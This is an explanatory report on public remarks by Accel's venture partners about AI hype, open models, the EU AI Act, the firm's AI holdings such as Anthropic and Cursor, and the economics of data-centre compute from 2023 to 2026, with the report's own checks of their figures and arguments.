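# What Accel's partners have said in public about AI progress, risk and regulation

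## Accel, its AI holdings and its partners' early views, 2023–2024

Accel is a venture capital firm that buys shares in young private companies and aims to sell them years later for far more. Arthur Patterson and Jim Swartz founded it in 1983. It now has offices in Palo Alto, San Francisco, London and India. Its portfolio has more than 800 companies, according to Accel's *Our latest fund* (2026). Its best-known investment dates from 2005, when it paid $12.7 million for a tenth of Facebook. That stake was worth $6.6 billion at Facebook's stock market debut seven years later, according to The Next Web's *Accel raises $5 billion for AI* (2026).

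Most of the money a venture firm invests comes from limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments, which commit capital to a fund for about a decade. The firm customarily charges them a yearly fee of about 2% and keeps about a fifth of any profit. A fifth of a gain the size of Facebook's would be about $1.3 billion. In April 2026 Accel raised $5 billion in funds for late-stage companies. Most of it went to Leaders Fund V, a growth fund (a fund that buys into companies with substantial revenue), with which Accel plans to make 20 to 25 investments averaging $200 million. In August it raised another $3.5 billion in funds for younger companies. Tech.eu's *Monzo and Lovable backer Accel raises enlarged $800M early-stage fund* (2026) breaks down that total by region.

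When Accel partners talk about AI in public, their audience includes limited partners deciding whether to commit to the next fund and founders choosing between investors. The value of the firm's holdings also depends partly on market sentiment about AI. These interests are a reason to give more weight to forecasts that events can test and to remarks that don't benefit the firm commercially. They don't make optimistic statements false, and the partners do see many startups. Vas Natarajan estimated in 2023 that the firm met a couple of thousand a year, most of them with some AI in the product.

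Nine Accel partners are relevant to this report. Rich Wong is a general partner who backed the software companies Atlassian and UiPath. Dan Levine joined in 2010 and sits on the boards of Scale AI and Vercel, according to his Accel profile, *Daniel Levine*. Philippe Botteri invests in cloud and security software and speaks for the firm's yearly Euroscape report. *Build, don't bind* (Loizos, 2025) reports that Sonali De Rycker, a general partner, warned at a London event against regulatory overreach in Europe. Miles Clements has spoken about the Anthropic and Cursor investments. The other four are Arun Mathew and three early-stage investors: Natarajan, who invests in data infrastructure and business software; Sara Ittelson, in consumer and business products; and Casey Aylward, in cloud, open-source and security companies.

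### What Accel owns in AI

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, on which many products are built. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones and need enormous sums for chips and data centres. The application layer consists of companies that sell products built on foundation models, usually models that someone else trained. One example is a coding tool that sends its user's request to Anthropic's Claude and puts the answer into the right file. Most of the AI companies that Accel advertises are in the application layer or supply tools to companies that are. Prayank Swaroop, a partner in India, argued for that choice in August 2026. He said in The Next Web's *Accel raised $3.5bn. Europe now gets the same fund as the US* that the early movers had gone into large language models and that the bigger opening for Indian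 startups was in applications.

Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, is among the oldest of these relationships. Accel met its founder, Alexandr Wang, around the company's start in 2016. The firm met Synthesia, a maker of AI-generated business video, in 2021. Accel backed Cursor, an AI code editor, in June 2025 at a valuation of $9.9 billion, and by March 2026 The Next Web was reporting talks at a valuation of around $50 billion. By April 2026 the portfolio also included Lovable, which turns plain-language descriptions into working software, and Vercel, which hosts web applications. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Cursor Backer Accel Raises $5 Billion for Big AI Bets* (2026) also lists Perplexity, an AI search company, in the portfolio.

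Anthropic is the exception to the application-layer pattern, and press accounts differ from the company's announcements on when Accel invested. The Next Web says Accel bought in during the Series G round at a valuation of $183 billion, but that was the Series F valuation, and Anthropic (2025) does not include Accel in its list of significant investors in that round. Anthropic (2026) does list Accel for the Series G, announced on 12 February at a valuation of $380 billion. The Series H announcement in May (Anthropic, 2026) does not mention Accel.

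| Round | Date | Raised | Valuation after the round | Accel among named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | No |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Yes |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | No |

These lists cover only significant investors, so Accel could have made a smaller purchase in another round. The size of its gain depends heavily on the entry price. The Next Web wrote in April that the stake had more than quadrupled, based on offers valuing Anthropic at roughly $800 billion. Measured from the Series G valuation of $380 billion, the same offers mean it had a little more than doubled. The Series H later valued the existing shares at about $900 billion, around 2.4 times the Series G price.

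### The 2023 podcast season

Accel devoted the first season of its podcast, *Spotlight On*, to AI, with twelve interviews in 2023, each hosted by an Accel partner. Many guests ran businesses that Accel had funded, though a few came from large companies. For instance, John Locke interviewed Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Google's Bard chatbot, according to Accel's episode list. The format is friendly, and a host has little reason to press a founder when Accel owns shares in the company.

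In the closing episode, which Accel released in early 2024, Natarajan, Ittelson and Aylward talked among themselves. Aylward asked whether AI was overhyped. "It honestly might be under hyped," Natarajan replied. He argued that the models were improving steeply, while companies absorb any new technology at their own slower pace. He said companies had spent 2023 experimenting with AI and would now start using it in earnest. He also said that AI changed what software could do, whereas the two previous waves Accel had invested in, mobile phones and cloud computing, had changed how software reached people.

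Ittelson agreed, although she thought there had been a silly period, now over, when people could impress others just by saying "AI" with enough flourish. But Daniel Yanisse, a guest that season who runs the background-check company Checkr, told Wong that AI was overhyped and would probably go through a few years of reality check before becoming mainstream over ten or more years.

Hype can't be measured, so nobody can settle this exactly. Revenue is the closest thing to a test, and it supports Natarajan's view. In February 2026, less than three years after earning its first revenue, Anthropic reported sales running at $14 billion a year. By May it put the figure above $47 billion, with no sign in these sales figures of a reality check in between.

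Natarajan predicted more specifically that 2024 would be "the year of open source innovation in AI". He said that developers all over the world build and maintain open technology, that businesses find it easier to adopt, and that it is "arguably more secure because you just have more eyes" on it. Aylward traced the momentum to Llama, the model that Meta had released to selected users in 2023 and whose weights then leaked. She had herself invested in Astral, which makes open-source tools for the Python programming language.

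The forecast has proved partly right. Meta released the very large Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 that December, and both came close to the best closed models of the time on many benchmarks. Companies have since adopted open models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it good, fast and cheap. But open models have not taken the lead, and the frontier developer Accel invested in keeps its weights closed.

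Natarajan's security claim is weaker than it sounds. "More eyes" is an old argument about source code, which a programmer can read line by line. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and inspecting them won't reliably reveal a hidden flaw. Anyone who downloads a model can also train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall it. Open models do offer a different security benefit, privacy, because a company can run one on its own machines without sending data to an outside supplier. Yanisse told Wong that some companies were worried about "feeding the big machine".

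### The staffing example

Natarajan's last prediction was about how many engineers companies would need. Technology chiefs were telling him that GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, raised their engineers' productivity by 25 to 30%. He then imagined a company that once needed 50 to 100 engineers getting the same output from 25 to 30.

The second figure does not follow from the first. If each engineer produced 25% more, 80 people could do the work of 100 (100 / 1.25). With a 30% gain, it would take about 77 (100 / 1.30). A team of 50 would shrink to between 38 and 40. For 25 to 30 people to do the work of 100, each would have to produce 3.3 to 4 times as much as before, a gain of 233 to 300%.

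It looks like a slip of the tongue that turned the percentage saved into the number of people left. Natarajan had given a sounder, nearly correct version a few months earlier in Accel's *Transcend’s Kate Parker on putting data back into the hands of users*, where he said that with the same gains a startup might grow to 75 engineers instead of 100. In the same conversation, he described startups that promised to cut a customer support team from 50 people to 10 or 15. He saw that this was awkward for software companies, which have usually charged per user and would need another way to charge for a product that reduces the number of users.

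The broader idea of leaner companies could still be right despite the bad arithmetic, because Copilot mostly completed lines of code in 2023, while the agents of 2026 carry out whole tasks. But the example led to a conclusion that was convenient for Accel. Natarajan said that lean, profitable companies that had never raised venture capital would make great candidates for the firm's own growth funds.

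### How safety came up

Four of the twelve interviews dealt with harm at some length, and each guest had a business reason to discuss it. Synthesia's software can make a realistic human figure speak a given script. Checkr helps employers decide whom to hire, Cinder sells software to teams that remove abuse from online platforms, and Transcend sells tools for controlling personal data. According to Accel's summary, Botteri and Synthesia's founder, Victor Riparbelli, discussed AI legislation and how to reduce harms, but the summary doesn't give Botteri's own opinion on either. The other three hosts gave their own opinions.

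Wong was the most candid. In Accel's *Checkr's Daniel Yanisse on tackling bias in people and AI*, he asked how a chief executive could get the productivity gains and still keep bias under control. Yanisse advised testing any AI used in hiring, and warned against handing a model 10,000 résumés and asking which to read. Wong also asked whether the big technology companies would end up owning the underlying models, and Yanisse did not know. When Yanisse asked in turn whether Wong was worried, he said, "I am still trying to make up my mind." Wong thought software and AI were probably the best chance of raising productivity and, with it, household income. He also expected some job displacement and a divide between those who gain from the technology and those who do not, and thought society would need many more efforts like Checkr's work to get people with criminal records into jobs. His willingness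 to discuss the drawbacks makes his view easier to take at face value. He has added little on the record since. The show notes of Joys of Compounding's *Rich Wong*, a podcast interview of well over an hour, list about five minutes on AI, the history of mobile technology and the contest between startups and established companies combined.

Ittelson, who sits on Cinder's board, was worried about misuse. She said in Accel's *Cinder’s Glen Wise on trust and safety threats and holding AI accountable* that small teams, including teams of bad actors, can now achieve a great deal. In her view, disinformation used to be worth the trouble only on platforms as large as Facebook, but once it costs almost nothing to produce, smaller sites without Facebook's defences become targets too. She thought that how far to trust an AI system should depend on how much is at stake in the decision and how many errors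 the user can tolerate. New features need closer human supervision, she said, because there is little data yet on how people use them. Asked about regulation, she said one could debate the merits of some of it, but she would always advise Accel's companies to comply.

Natarajan went furthest on regulation. He opened the Transcend interview by saying that AI might reorganise society in ways nobody could predict, and that it was worth thinking about what "systems of control" should look like. He said privacy, security, governance and safety had to be "first class principles" in how companies build. He told Parker that a company that puts its brakes in early can go fast afterwards, while safeguards added late would in some ways stifle innovation. He saw AI regulation as a natural extension of data protection law, which was partly right. The EU AI Act ranks uses of AI by risk, as Parker expected,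 but its separate rules for general-purpose models go well beyond personal data.

Ittelson and Natarajan each made an argument that helps sell their guest's product. If smaller platforms need defences, Cinder has customers, and if regulators keep tightening data rules, so does Transcend. The arguments may be correct, but Accel gives up nothing by making them. They concern what customers do with a model, and neither Ittelson nor Natarajan discussed what a frontier developer should have to do before releasing one.

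Some guests raised larger fears. In the Checkr interview, Yanisse mentioned the idea that AI might come to run the world and enslave humans, but felt that was still far off. Wang said more about such risks when Levine interviewed him in October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety. In Accel's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on the most powerful technological advancement*, he described the fear that AI will take over and threaten humanity, and another he found more convincing, that people will use it for weapons, biological attacks and hacking. Levine summed up this part of the answer as "Good for the world, bad for world peace" and asked for an example of business AI that his parents would understand. He was moving the interview along, so his response doesn't show whether he takes the danger seriously.

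Levine said people kept asking for his thoughts on AI, but "I have no idea what's going on". When Wang brought up the pressure on office jobs, Levine answered with Thomas Edison, who expected the phonograph to record office memos and did not foresee the music industry. Levine tends to be optimistic because nobody can predict what people will do with a new technology. But if the uses of AI are that hard to foresee, so are the harms, which makes his example about as good a reason for caution as for optimism.

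Natarajan ended the season by saying that it had "touched a little bit" on trust, safety and governance, and that these led into security, the theme of season two. That season's guests included the heads of the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and 1Password. No season was devoted to the separate problem of making sure that an AI model behaves as its developer intends.

### Botteri on Europe, October 2024

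Botteri focused on Europe's chances. Since 2016, Accel has published the Euroscape, a yearly survey of cloud software companies and the forerunner of its Globalscape report. Accel (2023) found that more than 60% of the past year's new cloud "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion, had been built around generative AI. In the 2024 edition, Accel predicted that AI and cloud funding would reach $79.2 billion by the end of that year, and that 2025 would bring an "agentic revolution", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The prediction about agents held up well for software development. Anthropic opened its coding agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025, and by February 2026, according to Anthropic, it was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

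Discussing the report on TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast, Botteri said it was "a bit too early to say that the race is over" for European startups. He thought the race was at a very early stage. In the show notes, *The race isn’t over for European AI startups*, Azevedo, Kell and colleagues write that Europe has a strong pool of talent but that its startups struggle to match the money of the American technology giants.

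Whether he was right depends on whether he meant the race to train frontier models or the race to build applications. Money matters most in training frontier models, where Europe was plainly at a disadvantage. Applications need far less of it, and Accel can point to the European companies Lovable, Synthesia and n8n, an automation company whose Series C round it led. Accel has since put money behind Botteri's view. Tech.eu reports that $800 million of the $3.5 billion Accel raised in August 2026 is for startups in Europe and Israel, the same amount as for those in the United States.

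## Sonali De Rycker and the EU AI Act, 2025

In May 2025, seven months after Botteri said it was too early to call the race over for European startups, Sonali De Rycker took up the same question at a TechCrunch event in London. She was hopeful, saying Europe had the founders, schools, capital and talent it needed, but she said it also faced "headwinds on regulation". She thought Europe had to become self-sufficient because it could count less on outside help.

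Loizos, who interviewed De Rycker on stage, quotes her directly on those points but only paraphrases her criticism of the EU AI Act itself. According to Loizos, De Rycker worried that the law covered too much and that the size of its fines might discourage startups from experimenting, though she accepted that rules have a place in sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance. The description of the StrictlyVC Download episode, *Accel partner Sonali De Rycker on AI, exits, and European tech*, confirms that the two discussed Europe's regulatory challenges.

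De Rycker also complained that company law differs too much between EU countries, and she wanted a "28th regime" to address this. A startup that expands from Sweden into Germany and Spain may have to deal with three sets of rules on setting up a company and issuing shares. A 28th regime would be a single set of EU company rules that a firm could choose instead of the national ones. In January 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced plans for one under the name EU Inc. It would not change the AI Act, which is already one law for all 27 EU countries, so it would not address De Rycker's separate complaint that AI law is too demanding across the EU.

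### What the Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or assists in surgery. Before selling such a system, a company must assess its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. At the third level, the main duty is openness, so a chatbot's users must know they are talking to a machine. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems in the lowest level, which has no new rules.

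The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, its term for what the industry calls foundation models. Article 53, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a developer to document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of its training data. The developer also has duties concerning copyright. If a model is capable enough or widely enough used to pose "systemic risks", its developer must also assess and reduce those risks.

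When De Rycker spoke in May 2025, only the Act's first eight bans and a duty to teach staff about AI applied. The duties on general-purpose models began that August, and the high-risk rules were not due until August 2026 at the earliest. She was predicting what the Act would do, since nobody could yet have measured the effect of its main provisions.

The maximum fine under the Act can be much lower for a startup than the headline figures. INNOQ, which publishes the Act with plain-language summaries, lists three ceilings: €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for a large company, but the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A startup with a turnover of €5 million that broke a rule in the middle tier could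 therefore be fined at most €150,000, or 3% of its turnover, which would hurt but is a hundredth of the €15 million figure.

The original Act was much harsher on companies that had just outgrown the small-firm category, which in EU law ends at 250 employees. For a company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the 2024 text capped the fine for the same breach at €15 million, or 15% of turnover. Growth funds typically invest in companies of that size, so De Rycker's case on fines was stronger for Accel's larger holdings than for its youngest ones.

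### Synthesia as a test case

The Act can apply to Synthesia, an AI video company, even though it is based in London. The law firm Cooley explains that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market.

| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark synthetic video so that software can detect it | Synthesia | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for products already on the market |
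| Tell viewers that a video is a deep fake | The customer who publishes it | 2 August 2026 |
| Guard against sexual images of real people made without consent | Synthesia, if its software could foreseeably produce them | 2 December 2026 |
| Document a general-purpose model and summarise its training data | The model's developer | 2 August 2025 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
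| Meet the high-risk requirements | Synthesia, only if it sold a product for a high-risk use such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |

The marking duty is the closest to Synthesia's business. The European Commission says that generated video must carry a machine-readable mark, which need not be visible to viewers. Visible disclosure is a separate duty, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* shows that it falls on "deployers", the Act's word for those who use a system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard places failure to mark videos in the middle tier of fines.

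If Synthesia uses another company's language model to help customers draft scripts, the other company has to document the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) takes on a developer's obligations only in exceptional cases. If Synthesia trained its own model for a narrow job, such as animating a presenter's face, that model would probably not count as general-purpose.

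For an ordinary business-video company, the Act's requirements are modest, mostly labelling and safeguards against abuse, so the worry about the law's reach seems exaggerated for this kind of startup. The requirements are heavier for products that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. A three-person company selling CV-sorting software would face the full list of high-risk requirements, whether or not it had trained the underlying model.

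### The burden on small firms

Gabriele Mazzini, whom the venture firm Brighteye bills as the person who wrote the Act, supports some of De Rycker's concern. In Brighteye's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he said that compliance costs could be prohibitive for startups, while larger corporations have the lawyers to cope. The Act does give small firms simpler paperwork, lower assessment fees and access to "sandboxes", where they can test a product under a regulator's supervision. Mazzini said these measures help but don't fundamentally shift the burden, because the Act exempts nobody for being small. He would have preferred duties that grow with a company's size, although he acknowledged that small companies can build harmful systems too.

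Startups made a similar case at the end of June 2025. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, got nearly 30 industry figures to sign a letter asking the EU to pause the Act. The signatories included Synthesia's chief operating officer, Steffen Tjerrild, and the heads of Lovable and the legal AI company Legora. Sifted names only some of the signatories, none of them an Accel partner. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, warned that startups might move elsewhere. But the Act would still apply to them unless they also gave up their European customers.

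Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of policy, told Sifted that without a common baseline each country would interpret and enforce the rules differently, which would fragment the single market. His call for the Act to be applied consistently is closer to De Rycker's argument for a 28th regime than to her worry about how strict the Act is.

Defenders of the Act reply that its most demanding duties fall on companies that can afford them. A commentary in Fortune (2025) counted about ten companies worldwide whose models are subject to the safety and security requirements, and called them some of the best-resourced corporations in history. It blamed startups' difficulties on inconsistent administration between countries. This is a good argument about frontier models, but it doesn't address the burden on small companies that sell hiring software.

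EU lawmakers have since conceded part of the startups' case. They wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, that the compliance burden had turned out "heavier than expected" because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. This supports the complaints about preparation and timing more than the complaint that the Act covers too much.

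### Whether regulation was the main obstacle

Three months before De Rycker spoke, Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz, had played down regulation as a cause of Europe's troubles. In Sifted's *A16z’s Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs* (2025), he said the most urgent bottleneck was "not necessarily policymakers or regulators". He blamed the heads of Europe's largest companies for being slow to adopt AI. He contrasted them with Discord, the American social media platform where he used to work, which was already trying out OpenAI's models in late 2022.

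Midha had an interest in saying so, because he sat on the boards of the French model developer Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs, which would both gain if large European companies bought more AI. But Mistral builds general-purpose models, so it has duties under the Act that most Accel companies don't. That gave Midha more reason than De Rycker to complain about the Act, which makes his answer more persuasive. De Rycker also agreed with part of his diagnosis, telling the London audience that American customers were more willing to experiment with AI.

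The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, argued in the same month as De Rycker's talk that loosening the rules could deprive Europe of democratic safeguards without making its companies more competitive. It said the real obstacles were persistent underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. It agrees with De Rycker about divided markets but contradicts her about money, because she counted capital among the things Europe already had.

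Funding figures partly support each of them. Pär-Jörgen Pärson, a partner at the venture firm Northzone, writes in *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI* (Pärson, 2026) that investment in European AI rose 58% in 2025 to a record $21.8 billion. The approaching high-risk rules did not scare investors away, although nobody can tell how much they would have invested without the Act. Yet Europe's total was smaller than the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in a single round in February 2026.

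Ben Fletcher, another Accel partner, said at a Fortune conference in May 2025 that many European startups move to the United States as they grow (Fortune, 2025). This fits De Rycker's account, but it fits Midha's equally well, because a company may leave to be near willing customers.

In June 2025 Botteri joined Jan Hammer of Index Ventures and Tom Hulme of GV, Google's venture arm, for a panel in London. Newcomer's *Investing in 2030* (2025) reports that all three saw openings for AI companies in highly regulated markets such as healthcare and law. Hammer explained that these industries had been slow to adopt new technology, but AI had become "a necessity for them to keep up". Botteri said that "Europe is generating leaders", citing Synthesia among others, and predicted that agents would change how most work is done within 12 to 24 months. He also expected AI to make cyberattacks worse while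 improving the tools against them, and promoted Cyera, a data security company in Accel's portfolio. Hulme saw "no end in sight" to how much the models would improve.

Accel later acted on the idea about regulated markets. It led a $550 million round for Legora, a legal AI company, in March 2026, according to Sifted's *Startup Europe*. But AI used in a heavily regulated industry is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. Software that helps a judge prepare a ruling is on the high-risk list, whereas a tool that helps a law firm review contracts generally is not. An investor can therefore be keen on legal AI and still be wary of the Act.

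### The Act in December 2026

The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also fixed much of the problem of fines for growing companies. For most breaches, "small mid-caps", which under EU law can have up to 750 employees, now face the lower of the two ceilings, as smaller firms do. The limit for the company with 400 employees and €100 million in turnover falls from €15 million to €3 million. The same company still risks a fine of up to €35 million for banned practices. The Omnibus also added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material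 or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The EU has only partly addressed Voica's complaint about divergent enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of most AI products built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. Companies that build on someone else's model, as most in the application layer do, still generally answer to national authorities.

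Rules for model developers have become tougher in practice, because since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from them, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines. Among Accel's holdings, this matters most to Anthropic, in which the firm is not known to have held a stake when De Rycker spoke.

Critics now fault the Act for opposite reasons. *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Colao, a former chief executive of Vodafone, still finds it too complex. Before the Omnibus passed, the think tank Funcas warned in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (Funcas, 2026) that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility without bringing it capital or scale. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief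 on AI* (2026) that the Act already covers agents. But *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing doubts, after a run of incidents with AI agents, about whether the Act's safeguards are sufficient and whether regulators have the resources to enforce them. Some politicians want to revive plans for a separate law on who pays when AI causes harm.

De Rycker, Botteri and Harry Nelis, another Accel partner in London, do not appear to have said publicly whether the Omnibus goes far enough.

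## The cost of computing power and the concentration of AI development, 2025–2026

In November 2025, at Web Summit in Lisbon, Botteri launched *Globalscape*, Accel's fullest written statement on the economics of AI. It replaces the firm's Euroscape reports and adds American companies. The report focuses on compute, the processing power, chiefly from chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run models. Accel (2025) expects AI applications and agents to need so much compute that companies will have to build on an enormous scale, and argues that they can afford to. It bases this argument on four estimates for 2026 to 2030.

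| Step | Accel's estimate | What it works out to |
|---|---|---|
| New data-centre capacity for AI | 117 gigawatts (GW) | Enough to power the UK, Italy and Spain |
| Capital expenditure to build it | About $4 trillion | $34 billion per gigawatt |
| Operating cash flow of five large technology companies | $5.5 trillion | The building would take 73% of it |
| Revenue needed to pay the investment back | $3.1 trillion | $620 billion a year on average |

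Accel equates the last figure with an extra 1–2% on the yearly growth of the world economy.

### Whether the companies can pay

Accel's capacity estimate of 117 GW for AI alone is on the high side. FTI Consulting forecast in January 2026 that the capacity of all the world's data centres, whether for AI or not, would grow by 115 GW, from about 60 GW in 2025 to about 175 GW in 2030. The property firm JLL expects an increase of 97 GW, from 103 to 200, according to Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026). This comparison is rough because the two forecasters disagree on how much capacity exists today.

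Accel's cost per gigawatt, on the other hand, looks low. Accenture puts the cost of a 100-megawatt AI data centre at $3.4 billion to $5.5 billion, or $34 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt, so Accel's figure is at the bottom of the range. At the top of the range, 117 GW would cost $6.4 trillion, more than all the cash flow Accel is counting on. McKinsey expects AI infrastructure to need $5.2 trillion, and thinks that is probably too low because it leaves out two of the five kinds of investor.

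Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after its running costs but before it buys equipment or pays shareholders. Accel's post projects a combined $5.5 trillion of it for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *Accel’s Report Outlines The Race For Compute Amid Surging Values*, Teare attributes the same total to a "Super Six" that also includes the chipmaker Nvidia. The difference matters because much of Nvidia's cash comes from selling chips to the others.

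Either way, the projection assumes fast growth. The six companies together generated $0.6 trillion in 2024. Five years at that level would bring in $3 trillion, which is less than the building costs, and reaching $5.5 trillion would take growth of about 16% a year. The total also combines money held by separate companies. Apple spends far less on data centres than the other four, and its cash doesn't fund Microsoft's construction. Botteri did acknowledge on stage that some of the money would have to come from the debt markets.

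### Why $3.1 trillion might pay for $4 trillion

Depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading the cost of equipment over the years it lasts, is the most likely explanation for how companies could recover $4 trillion from $3.1 trillion of revenue. The blogger mc notes in *AI as the 21st century utility?* that Accel spreads the cost of chips and buildings over five years in its slides. A company that buys $100 million of chips in 2030 would then count only $20 million of that as a cost that year.

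If companies spend the $4 trillion evenly, they will spend $0.8 trillion a year. By the end of 2030 they will have written off all of the first year's spending, four-fifths of the second year's, and so on down to a fifth of the last year's, for a total of $2.4 trillion. With electricity, staff and some profit added, $3.1 trillion is plausible. But "pay back" is too strong, because the remaining $1.6 trillion would be written off after 2030 and companies would still need years of further revenue from ageing chips.

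mc finds five years optimistic, given how quickly chips become obsolete, and calculates that a three-year life would add $673 billion to the revenue needed. The even-spending example gives a similar answer, $800 billion. PwC, however, expects owners to replace chips every four to six years, which fits Accel's assumption. PwC's larger worry is that earlier infrastructure booms needed less money once the network was in place, whereas this one needs spending, and therefore AI revenue, to keep rising for decades.

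Accenture estimates that a year's delay to a 100-megawatt site costs an AI model provider more than $1 billion in deferred revenue. At that rate, 117 GW opened at a steady pace over the five years would bring in about $2.9 trillion by the end of 2030, close to Accel's target of $3.1 trillion. But that is what computing power can earn while it is scarce, and it is much less clear that a gigawatt will earn as much once there are several times as many.

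### From AI revenue to economic growth

The step from revenue to growth is the weakest in the argument. Accel presumably means percentage points, which would raise world growth from about 3% a year to 4% or 5%. Accel says the investment requires "only" this, but it would be an extraordinary acceleration.

The calculation also depends on who gets the benefit. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025. One extra percentage point of growth every year would add about $18 trillion of output over five years, and two points would add about $35 trillion. The $3.1 trillion is 18% of the smaller amount and 9% of the larger. Accel's equation therefore works if data-centre owners collect between 9 and 18 cents of every extra dollar that AI creates, with the rest going to application companies, their customers and everyone else. They could collect that much, but price competition could just as well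 leave them with less.

AI companies could also earn the $3.1 trillion, and investors could get their return, without any extra economic growth, if businesses paid for AI with money they now spend on other software or on wages. The revenue would therefore not prove that the growth Accel describes had happened, and AI companies could miss that revenue even if it had.

Accel's written version says that if AI raises productivity by a given amount, that should close the funding gap. Botteri was more confident in Lisbon. According to Teare, he said that if you don't think generative AI will raise global GDP by 1–2%, "then I'm not sure why we're doing all this". This infers the size of the payoff from the size of the spending, but investors have overbuilt before, as when telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. His claim was also smaller than the written one. A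 single 1–2% rise in GDP is worth $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion a year, whereas growth that is one or two points faster for five years leaves the economy 5–10% larger.

There is some evidence that building data centres for AI is already adding to growth. S&P Global estimates that US output in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percentage point larger than it would have been if spending on data centres and related technology had followed its earlier trend. It leaves open whether using the data centres will make the economy more productive, as Accel's argument requires.

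### Concentration without a discussion of risk

In 2023 Wong asked whether the big technology companies would end up owning the underlying models. According to Accel's 2025 figures, the Super Six were worth $20.7 trillion together and made up about half of the Nasdaq Composite, an index of more than 3,000 American-listed shares. Botteri told the Lisbon audience he didn't think the industry had ever been so concentrated.

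Private funding was nearly as concentrated. Accel expected cloud and AI companies in the United States, Europe and Israel to raise $184 billion in 2025, almost 80% more than in 2024. OpenAI raised $47 billion of this, Anthropic $19 billion and Elon Musk's xAI $15 billion, together $81 billion, or 44% of the total. The growth rate implies that companies raised a little over $100 billion in 2024, so Accel's forecast of $79.2 billion for that year was nearly a quarter too low.

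Accel attributes the concentration to the cost of staying in front, because few companies have the cash to keep investing at the necessary rate. It does not describe this as a risk to anyone, including investors, and its post on the report does not mention AI safety or regulation. French Tech Journal's *AI Applications Best Bet For EU Startups To Win Against US Leviathans* does list "Security and Governance" among the business opportunities for European startups.

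An application company with only three or four possible suppliers has little protection if they raise prices or launch a competing product. The public also depends on a few boards to judge when a powerful model is safe to release. Concentration does help regulators in one way, because they have fewer companies to watch. Accel's report leaves out these effects. An investor's report need not cover all of them, but this is a large omission from the document in which Accel deals most directly with who controls AI.

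Accel also had a financial interest in frontier AI development as an investor in Anthropic. Teare's article from the launch, published three months before Anthropic named Accel in its Series G announcement, already lists Anthropic among Accel's investments. This supports The Next Web's account that Accel first invested at the lower valuation of $183 billion.

### Botteri's advice to Europe

Botteri concluded from these figures that Europe should put its money into applications and not try to compete on compute, according to Resultsense's summary of his interview with Sifted. American model developers were attracting $106 billion and European ones $4 billion. The gap was much smaller in applications, which attracted $45 billion in the United States and $30 billion in Europe and Israel. That is 66% of the American level, up from 39% in 2018 and 10% in 2016. Botteri said Europe could have "clear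 global leadership" in applications.

In October 2024 he was vague about which AI race he thought Europe could still win. By November 2025 he accepted that Europe lacked the tens of billions of dollars that large general-purpose models require, but he still saw room for smaller, specialised models. His example was H Company, a French company in Accel's portfolio whose model operates a computer on the user's behalf.

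The advice suits Accel, which has invested in five of the six "global champions" its report names from Europe and Israel: Cyera, Helsing, Lovable, n8n and Synthesia. The exception is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Accel's $800 million European fund can make a real difference to companies like these, but it would have covered little more than 1% of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. But Accel also holds shares in Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out computing power for AI.

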